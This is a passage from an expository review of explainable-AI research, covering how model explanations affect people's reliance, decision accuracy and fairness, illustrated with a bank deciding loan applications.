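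Narratives increased people's reliance on the model but did not measurably improve their accuracy. The increase in reliance was significant only for neutral explanations. It was smaller for persuasive ones and seemed to taper off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but with narratives, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it is less reliable than the main result. The pattern also doesn't fully explain why accuracy stayed flat. If people followed both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, and 70% of the predictions were right, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. An effect that small would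 be easy to miss with 80 people in each explanation group.

Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction before making any decision, so the experiment can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with it.

### Explanations compared with evidence

An alternative is to show people the evidence behind the model's advice so they can check it. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people who used an AI system to check claims about, for example, whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants saw the system's verdict and its confidence, and could open two documents it had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

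One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as conflicts between the documents. The third group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
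| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. People in all three groups were fairly good at avoiding wrong verdicts, and the documents are a likely reason. They said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked source links only 22% to 28% of the time, so it may help to show evidence on the same screen.

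Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. People without explanations opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for the groups that had them. Skipping documents saves effort if the explanation is accurate, but someone who reads only the explanation could miss a document that contradicts it.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the system. The results fit this view, but everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. A direct test would need four groups, given explanations, evidence, both, or neither.

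People who reported more trust used the AI's verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43) and the documents less (−0.29). They filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they might have checked less because they trusted the system, or trusted it less because checking had exposed its mistakes.

For the bank, the evidence behind a refusal would be the applicant's credit file. If the file was out of date, an attribution could still describe the model accurately, but an officer who saw only the attribution would miss the error.

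### Should researchers measure trust at all?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace much of explainable AI to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2016 with users' trust as its central aim. They argue that explanations have failed to achieve this aim and that experts should test and certify systems instead. They compare this to paracetamol, which people take safely although scientists don't fully understand how it works. A loan officer could learn from certification whether to trust the model overall, but not whether to accept its advice about a particular applicant.

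Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, would keep explanations but stop judging them by trust. They argue that trust should grow as people find a system reliable and helpful through use. They warn that a designer who aims for trust directly may produce an explanation that hides the system's limits, and they compare this to gaming a metric. The empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' study show how little effort it might take to gain trust this way.

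Davis and colleagues recommend choosing a task that the explanation should help with, then comparing people who have both the model and the explanation with people who have only the model. If people with the explanation do no better, the claim that it is useful has failed. A claim about trust is harder to refute, since either a rise or a fall can count as success, depending on whether the researcher thinks people trusted the model too little or too much. Davis and colleagues would measure trust only in long-term studies of real use that consider the whole system.

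The case for measuring trust is that a useful system doesn't help people who refuse to use it. Davis and colleagues themselves quote a 2005 paper by Bilgic and Mooney, which argued that users must trust and accept a system's recommendations to benefit from them. Most experiments can't test this because they pay participants to look at the advice every time, whereas loan officers at work can close the window that shows it.

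In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), nine teams of experienced players competed in trivia tournaments with AI teammates that could answer some questions on their own. Teams could lose points for a wrong answer, so they could mute an AI for the rest of a game. One team did so immediately after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

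Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than the researchers estimated they would have scored without it. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They usually muted too late, and when they muted too early, it was by almost ten questions out of twenty. Giving up on a system too soon can therefore lose points, and a study that only counts how often people follow each piece of advice would miss that loss.

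The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, which supports Davis and colleagues' view that trust comes from experience. The explanations that players saw on other questions were a less reliable guide. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Answers whose explanations were grounded in evidence from the question were more likely both to be chosen and to be right. These are correlations from real games, so they don't show that changing the explanations would change players' choices.

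Both arguments can be right, because the benefit of a system depends on how useful it is and how much people use it:

benefit = share of applications where officers use the system × extra correct decisions per application

Suppose a design that makes officers think first adds 5 correct decisions per 100 applications when they use it, but they use it for only half of the applications. The bank then gains 2.5 correct decisions per 100. A simpler design that adds 3 but that officers use 90% of the time gains 2.7. The bank can measure both the added correct decisions and the rate of use directly by recording decisions and how often officers open the system over several months. A trust questionnaire could then help it find out why some officers stopped using the system.

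## Do explanations improve decisions?

The bank cares about trust and reliance mainly because they affect its decisions. It can measure those decisions more directly by giving its officers past loans with known outcomes and counting how many they judge correctly. Choosing what to compare that count with is harder.

### The four conditions

To show what an explanation adds, a study needs four results on the same cases. Suppose the bank gets these:

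| Condition | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 70% |
| Model alone | 80% |
| Officer with the model's prediction | 82% |
| Officer with the prediction and an explanation | 82% |

Three subtractions then answer three different questions:

benefit of the whole system = with explanation − officer alone = 82 − 70 = 12 points

benefit of the explanation = with explanation − with prediction = 82 − 82 = 0 points

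complementary gain = with explanation − better of officer alone and model alone = 82 − 80 = 2 points

The officers and the model together did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But the explanation added nothing, because the officers did just as well with the prediction alone. Without the prediction-only group, the bank might have credited the explanation with all 12 points. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group in an experiment on two-choice decisions. Predictions tended to help people, but explanations didn't specifically improve their decisions.

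The model-alone condition needs no participants, but the model has to face the same cases as the people. It also helps to know how often both are wrong:

ceiling = 100% − share of cases that both get wrong

If the officers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of cases, and someone who always knew which of the two to follow would score 94%. But if the officers are also wrong on every case the model gets wrong, that score falls to 80%, and they can't beat the model just by choosing between its answer and their own.

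### Teams that beat both members

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had seemed to help and found that the AI alone had nearly always done better than people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same pattern, with average errors of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

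Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each group had around 100 people, and those judging reviews could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

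The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, a tougher baseline than the prediction alone. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the prediction and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. The margin of error on the one-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than a point. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone (complementary performance), but no kind of explanation, even one written by an expert, significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence.

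Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. This may be because someone who doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to work out which answer is right.

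### Showing the prediction first and the explanation second

In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap or a written explanation.

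| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved only accuracy, and the explanation improved only confidence. In an analysis of 206 answers, the reported percentages imply that explanations reduced the number of correct answers by three when the AI was right and left it unchanged when the AI was wrong.

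People had already decided what to do about the prediction by the time they saw the explanation, and some may not have wanted to reconsider. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving five groups of 20 students different kinds of help. Students scored 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no kind of help was significantly better than showing only the prediction. The AI scored 60%, so most groups would have scored higher by copying its answers.

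Explanations made a large difference in the third experiment, on LSAT questions. These are the results for four groups of 20 students, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time:

| Help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
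| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations scored 24 points higher than those who saw only the prediction, and they were better both at following good advice and at correcting bad advice. This is the clearest success for explanations among these experiments, but the groups were small and none worked without the AI. The students with the language model's explanations beat the AI, but they might have done as well on their own. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot, people answered 67% of a different set of LSAT questions correctly without help.

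### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, which matters here because the effect of explanations may be too small for one experiment to detect. To compare different tasks, researchers express each result in standard deviations:

effect size = difference between the groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If individual officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect size of 0.1 means 1.5 points.

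*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27, including some of the same ones. Both covered classification tasks and compared separate groups of people.

| Meta-analysis | Prediction and explanation vs. no help | Prediction and explanation vs. prediction |
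|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 |

If Haag's averages held for the bank's officers, they would gain about 8 points from the whole system, with explanations contributing a little over 1 of those points. An experiment would need about 1,940 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so a typical null result is compatible with a small benefit.

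Even that small benefit is uncertain. Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

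The two meta-analyses also treated confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI help without an explanation. Their averages, although close, therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

Although the average effect is near zero, explanations may still help or harm decisions in a particular study. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. For the bank, that range runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11.

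#### Comparing teams with their better member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to test whether human-AI teams achieve complementary performance, which they call synergy. On average, teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (−0.23). The effect size for this second comparison was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without, a difference that wasn't significant. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with and without them also differed in other ways.

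Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was better (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Two experiments used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. People who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with the AI's help, while people who scored 81% alone at classifying birds reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

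*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer synthesis that covers generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human–AI teams again beat people working alone (effect size 0.53) but did not beat the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). This time, the gains over people working alone were significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

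That finding may reflect better explanations, which would fit the LSAT result. But the analysis doesn't compare explanations with predictions alone, and the experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

*AutoAnalysis* also links better results to dividing the work between people and AI. In an experiment described in the 2024 review, an AI classified the images where its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. A bank could compare this arrangement with giving officers explanations, because it may gain more from letting them concentrate on the cases that are hard for the model.

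### Experts and realistic cases

Most of these experiments used students or online workers, and *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other people. Experiments on experts doing familiar work are a better guide to how the bank's officers would perform.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) included radiologists looking for lung lesions. Those given explanations were significantly more precise than those using the AI without them, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they reported were real. Radiologists tend to be cautious because missing a lesion is worse than reporting one that isn't there, so the researchers added precision as a measure. But radiologists can also become more precise by reporting only the obvious lesions, so a study needs to check how many they missed too.

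Gor and colleagues ran trivia tournaments with experienced players. In one part, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have scored 77.6%.

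This is strong complementary performance, but every team saw explanations, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much the explanations contributed. In the recordings, agreement between AIs accounted for 54.8% of the decisions to revise an answer, players' own knowledge for 35.0% and explanations for 4.4%. Explanations may have mattered more when they cited specific clues from the question, because teams then abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

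#### How simplified studies can mislead

Researchers often include many AI mistakes so that they can study how people respond to them. This can change which design looks best. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, people with written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities instead, they followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. If people kept behaving the same way, their accuracy would depend on the AI's:

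accuracy = AI's accuracy × share of right answers followed + (1 − AI's accuracy) × share of wrong answers corrected

| AI's accuracy | With explanations | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the experiment | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 77.4% | 72.0% |

By this calculation, explanations lead to better decisions once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time. The differences between these groups weren't significant, and people might trust a better AI more, so the calculation doesn't show that explanations would help in practice. But because the result depends on how often the AI is wrong, the bank should test its officers on cases where the AI makes mistakes at a realistic rate.

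Simplified studies also tend to count every mistake equally. Suppose explanations lead loan officers to approve 30 more good loans and 10 more bad ones out of 1,000 applications. The officers make 20 more correct decisions, so their accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. But if a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $8,000, the bank is $50,000 worse off.

### When people can check the answer

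A possible reason for the mixed results is that people check advice only when checking is cheap compared with its benefit:

value of checking = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × gain from correcting it

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of applications, reading the whole credit file reveals half of its mistakes, and correcting one saves $400. Checking is then worth an average of $20 per application. If reading the file takes an officer half an hour and costs $30, she should skip it. An explanation that directs her to the relevant entry might cut the cost to $5 and make checking worthwhile, as long as she still finds enough mistakes.

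A related idea is that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. For example, an explanation of a sum can show the working, which anyone can follow, but a feature attribution may describe the model perfectly without showing whether the prediction is right.

These ideas fit several of the results:

| Task and explanation | Could it make the answer easier to check? | Effect compared with no explanation |
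|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with a heatmap or written reasons | Not much, because people still had to work out the pattern | No measurable gain |
| Beer reviews, with highlighted words | Not much, because judging a review took only about 17 seconds | No measurable gain |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend, with decision rules | No, because the outcome was in the future | No measurable gain |
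| LSAT questions, with a language model's reasons | Yes, because people could compare the argument with the text | 24 points |

Other results fit less well. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the experts' explanations of LSAT questions were also written arguments that people could check, but they didn't significantly help. One reason might be that they were at most two sentences long, but that is a guess made after seeing the result. Röber and colleagues found that interval counterfactuals improved people's estimates of house prices, although nobody could use them to verify a price.

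Highlighted words made people follow more wrong advice about beer reviews, and easier checking doesn't explain that result either. Bansal and colleagues point out that a reader could stop at a highlighted sentence near the start and miss a negative ending. Highlights like these make it easier to agree with the AI but not to find its mistakes.

A fair test would measure how hard it is to check a model's answers before measuring the accuracy of people's decisions. Researchers could time people as they check a sample of answers with and without explanations, and count the mistakes those people find. The researchers could then predict which explanations would improve decisions and test those predictions.

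On this account, the bank can probably expect only modest benefits from explanations. No explanation lets an officer verify that an applicant will repay a loan, but she can check whether the debt in the applicant's file is still correct. An explanation that links each reason to its source in the file therefore seems more promising than one that only lists the reasons.

### Time, confidence and learning

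An explanation that improves accuracy can still take too long to use. Suppose an officer takes 10 minutes per application and gets 82% right. In an eight-hour day she decides 48 applications and gets about 39 right. If explanations raise her accuracy to 84% but she now needs 12 minutes per application, she decides 40 and gets about 34 right. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the extra time depends on how many applications are waiting and how serious each mistake is.

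In Röber and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations took 5% to 7% longer on average than those without, but the difference wasn't significant. Explanations could save time without changing accuracy, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss that benefit.

Confidence is harder to interpret, because a rise is useful only if people become surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones:

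confidence gap = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Bansal and colleagues had people judge beer reviews with help from an AI. In one group that saw explanations, 70% found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, but the group with explanations was no more accurate. Unjustified confidence can make mistakes harder to correct. When the AI disagreed with them, Cohen and colleagues' least confident participants switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched only 35.9% of the time.

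Explanations might also teach people something they can use later. To find out, the bank would have to take away the model and test its officers alone:

learning from explanations = later accuracy of officers trained with explanations − later accuracy of officers trained with predictions only

In the second part of their experiment, Röber and colleagues removed both the predictions and the explanations and found no significant difference in how well the groups estimated house prices. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, practising with useful explanations didn't reduce people's later errors significantly more than seeing only the right answers did.

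Haag's average doesn't capture this benefit, because the meta-analysis left out studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with the next one. The trivia teams improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end, but they may have learned this from experience with the AIs rather than from the explanations. To separate the two effects, the bank could train some new officers with explanations and others without, then a few months later have both groups decide the same past loans on their own.

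## Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Loan officers who make better decisions on average can still make worse ones about some groups of applicants. Explanations might help people notice that a model is unfair, change the decisions people make with it, or describe the model less accurately for some groups than for others. These are separate effects, so a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

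### Measuring fairness

Two measures of fairness are common. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

demographic parity gap = share of group A approved − share of group B approved

Equal error rates require each kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups. For loans, the mistakes are refusing people who would repay and approving people who wouldn't. Suppose the bank runs its model on 100 past borrowers from each group:

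| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid and whom the model approves | 72 of 80 | 54 of 60 |
| Borrowers who defaulted and whom the model approves | 4 of 20 | 8 of 40 |
| Total approved | 76% | 62% |

The model refuses 10% of the good borrowers and approves 20% of the bad ones in both groups, so the error rates are equal. But the demographic parity gap is 14 points. The model refuses only six people in group B who repaid, so to close the gap by approving 14 more people from that group, the bank would have to approve at least eight who defaulted. The measures conflict because the groups repaid at different rates. The bank has to decide which measure matters more, and that is partly an ethical question, since past discrimination may have caused the difference in repayment.

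### Noticing an unfair model

In an experiment by Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, 160 online workers judged a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained one version on the COMPAS data, which have a known racial bias, and another on a copy that they had altered to reduce the bias. Each participant saw one version and one style of explanation:

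| Style | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against a prediction of reoffending |
| Demographic | For each category, such as an age group, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's features would reverse the prediction |
| Case | The share of past defendants with identical features who had the predicted outcome |

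Participants rated the fairness of predictions for six defendants. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction in the version of the model trained on the original data. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the biased version as less fair than the corrected one. Explanations of the individual case (sensitivity and case) exposed the difference between defendants better than explanations of the whole model, but only the contrast between sensitivity and influence explanations was clearly significant.

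People's reactions also depended on what they already believed. About a third of participants thought that using race was fair or had no view either way, and they didn't rate the biased version as less fair. Dodge and colleagues had expected sensitivity explanations to best expose the biased version's race-dependent predictions. They found significant evidence of this only after including participants' views on using race in the analysis. They chose that analysis after trying several combinations of personal factors, so the result needs repeating.

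Low ratings may also have had causes other than race. The race-dependent predictions were all close calls, with an average confidence of 52% in the biased version. A case explanation would therefore have shown that only about half of similar defendants had the predicted outcome. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people.

The experiment made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Race reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants in the test data, or 2.3%, but for two of the six that each participant saw. For someone who reads n randomly chosen explanations:

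chance of seeing a race-dependent prediction = 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

Six explanations give a 13% chance, and it takes about 130 to reach 95%. A program could instead change the race in every defendant's record and count how many decisions change, which requires no explanations.

### Why a missing attribute doesn't show fairness

Changing only race can also miss unfairness that comes from other features. Suppose the bank's model isn't given an applicant's group, but refuses everyone who has been employed for less than two years and approves everyone else. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B have been employed for less than two years, the model approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. An accurate attribution would still give group membership a value of zero, because the model doesn't use it. Years employed acts as a proxy for group membership, which means it carries some of the same information.

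In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and found some that assumed a model must satisfy demographic parity if a protected attribute, such as race or sex, has low importance. Deck and colleagues point out that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between features, so they won't show the bank that years employed is a proxy.

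Removing the attribute can even harm the group it is meant to protect. Suppose many people in group B have short employment records because they took time off to raise children, and they repay as reliably as anyone else. In group A, a short record does indicate a higher risk of default. A model that uses the applicant's group as an input can treat the two cases differently, but a model without that input will penalise short records in both groups. Deck and colleagues give a similar example about college admissions, where some applicants can afford to retake a test and others can't, so the same score may mean different things.

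People can also make an unfair model's explanations look fair, so a bank's own explanations are weak evidence that its model is fair.

### Do people make fairer decisions?

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, directly tested how explanations affect people's decisions. They had 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, and the other two saw highlighted words that had influenced the prediction.

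The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife" and, less obviously, "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, and all six wrong recommendations followed gender stereotypes. The AI mislabeled three of the four female professors as teachers, but none of the three male professors.

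| Words highlighted | Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Correct decisions | Gap between women and men in professors wrongly called teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 59.5% | 19.3 points |
| Relevant to the job | 3.53 | 56.9% | Wider |
| Gendered | 2.54 | 58.0% | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Gendered highlights made error rates more equal but didn't improve appropriate reliance. Participants who saw gendered words became more willing to overrule the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mislabeled more male professors as teachers. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI with gendered highlights than with job-related ones.

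The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose its officers wrongly refuse 10 of 100 good borrowers in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. If an explanation makes them suspicious of the model, they might refuse 20 in each group instead. The gap falls from 20 points to zero, but the officers still refuse 40 good borrowers, and 10 more people in group A are denied a loan they would have repaid. If the officers had instead corrected 20 of the wrong refusals in group B, the gap would also be zero, but they would refuse only 20 good borrowers. The bank should report the number of mistakes in each group along with the gap.

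#### Why perceived fairness can be misleading

The AI made the same recommendations in every condition, so its own errors were just as unequal whichever words participants saw. Participants' fairness ratings still differed by a full point out of five. The highlights showed them which words the AI used, but they couldn't work out its error rates without knowing who was really a professor. One of the three statements in the questionnaire was directly about whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The ratings therefore measured whether people approved of the AI's apparent reasons, and a model with acceptable reasons can still make most of its mistakes about one group.

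People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But they overruled right and wrong recommendations alike, so distrust didn't help them find the mistakes.

Refused applicants' opinions may be even harder to interpret. Deck and colleagues cite a study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable, and people tended to see negative outcomes as unfair whatever explanation they were given. If the bank approved more applicants, its fairness ratings would probably rise even if the gap between groups grew.

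### Are explanations equally good for every group?

An explanation method can itself treat groups unequally. Suppose the bank fits a surrogate to its model and measures their agreement separately for each group:

| | Applicants | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Group B | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate is wrong for 23% of group B and only 3% of group A, even though the overall figure looks excellent. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes two measures for this problem: the gap between groups, here 20 points, and how far the worst-served group falls below the average, here 18 points.

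They also proved that unequal errors can hide an unfair model. Count an error as +1 if the surrogate approves someone the model refuses, and −1 if it does the reverse. Then:

surrogate's parity gap − model's parity gap = average error for A − average error for B

Suppose the model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 30 points. If all 23 of the surrogate's errors in group B are wrong approvals, it approves 63% of that group. If its 27 errors in group A are 18 wrong approvals and nine wrong refusals, it approves 71% of that group. The gap shrinks to 8 points, and an auditor who examined only the surrogate would miss most of the difference. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals in group B had nearly balanced, the surrogate would show roughly the right gap but still be wrong about 23 people.

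#### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, hospital patients and criminal defendants. The largest gap in agreement was 20.6 points, between men and women in the income data, when LIME explained a neural network. The group with lower agreement was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have been the larger of the two, which means that minorities don't always get the worst explanations.

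The size of a gap also depends on how researchers measure it. One alternative doesn't depend on the cut-off between the two decisions, and measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the people the model accepts from those it rejects. With this measure, the gap between men and women was 3.0 points instead of 20.6, and the largest gap for LIME on any dataset was 6.6. In several other tests, the gaps were close to zero.

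SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its values then match the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, as a bank would if it gave applicants only the top three.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) added slight noise to all but the five features that an explanation ranked highest, then measured how much the prediction changed. A large change means that the explanation missed something important. On this test, SHAP explanations differed significantly in quality between groups in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

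Dai and colleagues also compared stability, agreement between reruns, and the number of features in each explanation across groups. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant gap between groups, compared with about eight expected by chance. Gaps in fidelity and in the number of features were the most common, and only one of 36 comparisons of reruns showed a gap. Explanations with more features for one group aren't necessarily unfair, since the model may use more information about that group. Shortening them to match could make them less accurate.

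Better training only sometimes helps. Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to cases that LIME's simple models got wrong, which reduced the gaps on three of four datasets when the model was a neural network. Balancing the groups in the training data for decision-tree surrogates mostly didn't help, and in one case widened the gap considerably.

Neither team tested whether these gaps affect people's decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and found that larger gaps in explanation quality led to larger gaps in decision accuracy. But they assumed that explanations affect the officer's accuracy, using figures from experiments on a different task, so the simulation shows only what would follow if that were true.

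#### Advice that costs one group more

Equally accurate explanations can leave one group worse off. Suppose refused applicants in group A need to reduce their debt by an average of $3,000 to get approved, and those in group B by $9,000. Even if every counterfactual were true and both groups had the same approval and error rates, group B would find the advice much harder to follow. Deck and colleagues describe this as a question of fair recourse, which ordinary fairness measures don't capture.

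People also have to understand the advice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that parity in attributions isn't enough unless all groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations. The bank could test understanding by asking refused applicants which changes would get them approved, then comparing the share in each group who answer correctly.

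### Which claimed benefits hold up?

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in their 175 articles into seven types and raised objections to each:

| Claimed benefit of explanations | Main objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair in general | An understandable model can still be unfair |
| They show whether a model is fair | The importance of a protected attribute doesn't determine outcomes |
| They reveal the source of unfairness | Someone has to define unfairness first |
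| They help developers remove it | Removing information about a group can harm that group |
| They help people judge fairness | Explanations can mislead, and some audits don't need them |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may feel this way about an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | People may overrule the wrong decisions |

The main database search ended in September 2022, but the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues gives direct evidence for the last two objections. Dodge and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about judging fairness, at least for people who already object to a model using race and who see an explanation that mentions race.

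The claim about finding the source of unfairness seems the most promising, provided that the bank has already measured a gap. SHAP can divide up the gap between two groups' average scores, just as it does for one applicant's score:

gap in average scores = Σ (feature's average attribution in A − its average attribution in B)

Suppose group A scores 10 points higher on average, and the differences in attribution are 8 points for years employed, 2 for savings, 1 for debt and −1 for income. The bank then knows to look at years employed first. The calculation doesn't show whether that part of the gap is justified, or why the groups' employment records differ. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that nobody can establish the fairness of explanations from observational data without causal assumptions.

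The bank could then train a model that treats career breaks differently and compare approval and error rates for both groups before and after the change. The attributions would have helped the bank decide what to try, but it would need the new rates to tell whether the decisions had become fairer.

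## Do language models' written explanations report what drove the answer?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, a program that generates text a word or part of a word at a time. It reads each application, recommends a decision and writes the reason itself. The refused applicant gets the same sentence as before, that she owes a lot for her income and has little saved, but it is no longer derived from SHAP values or a rule.

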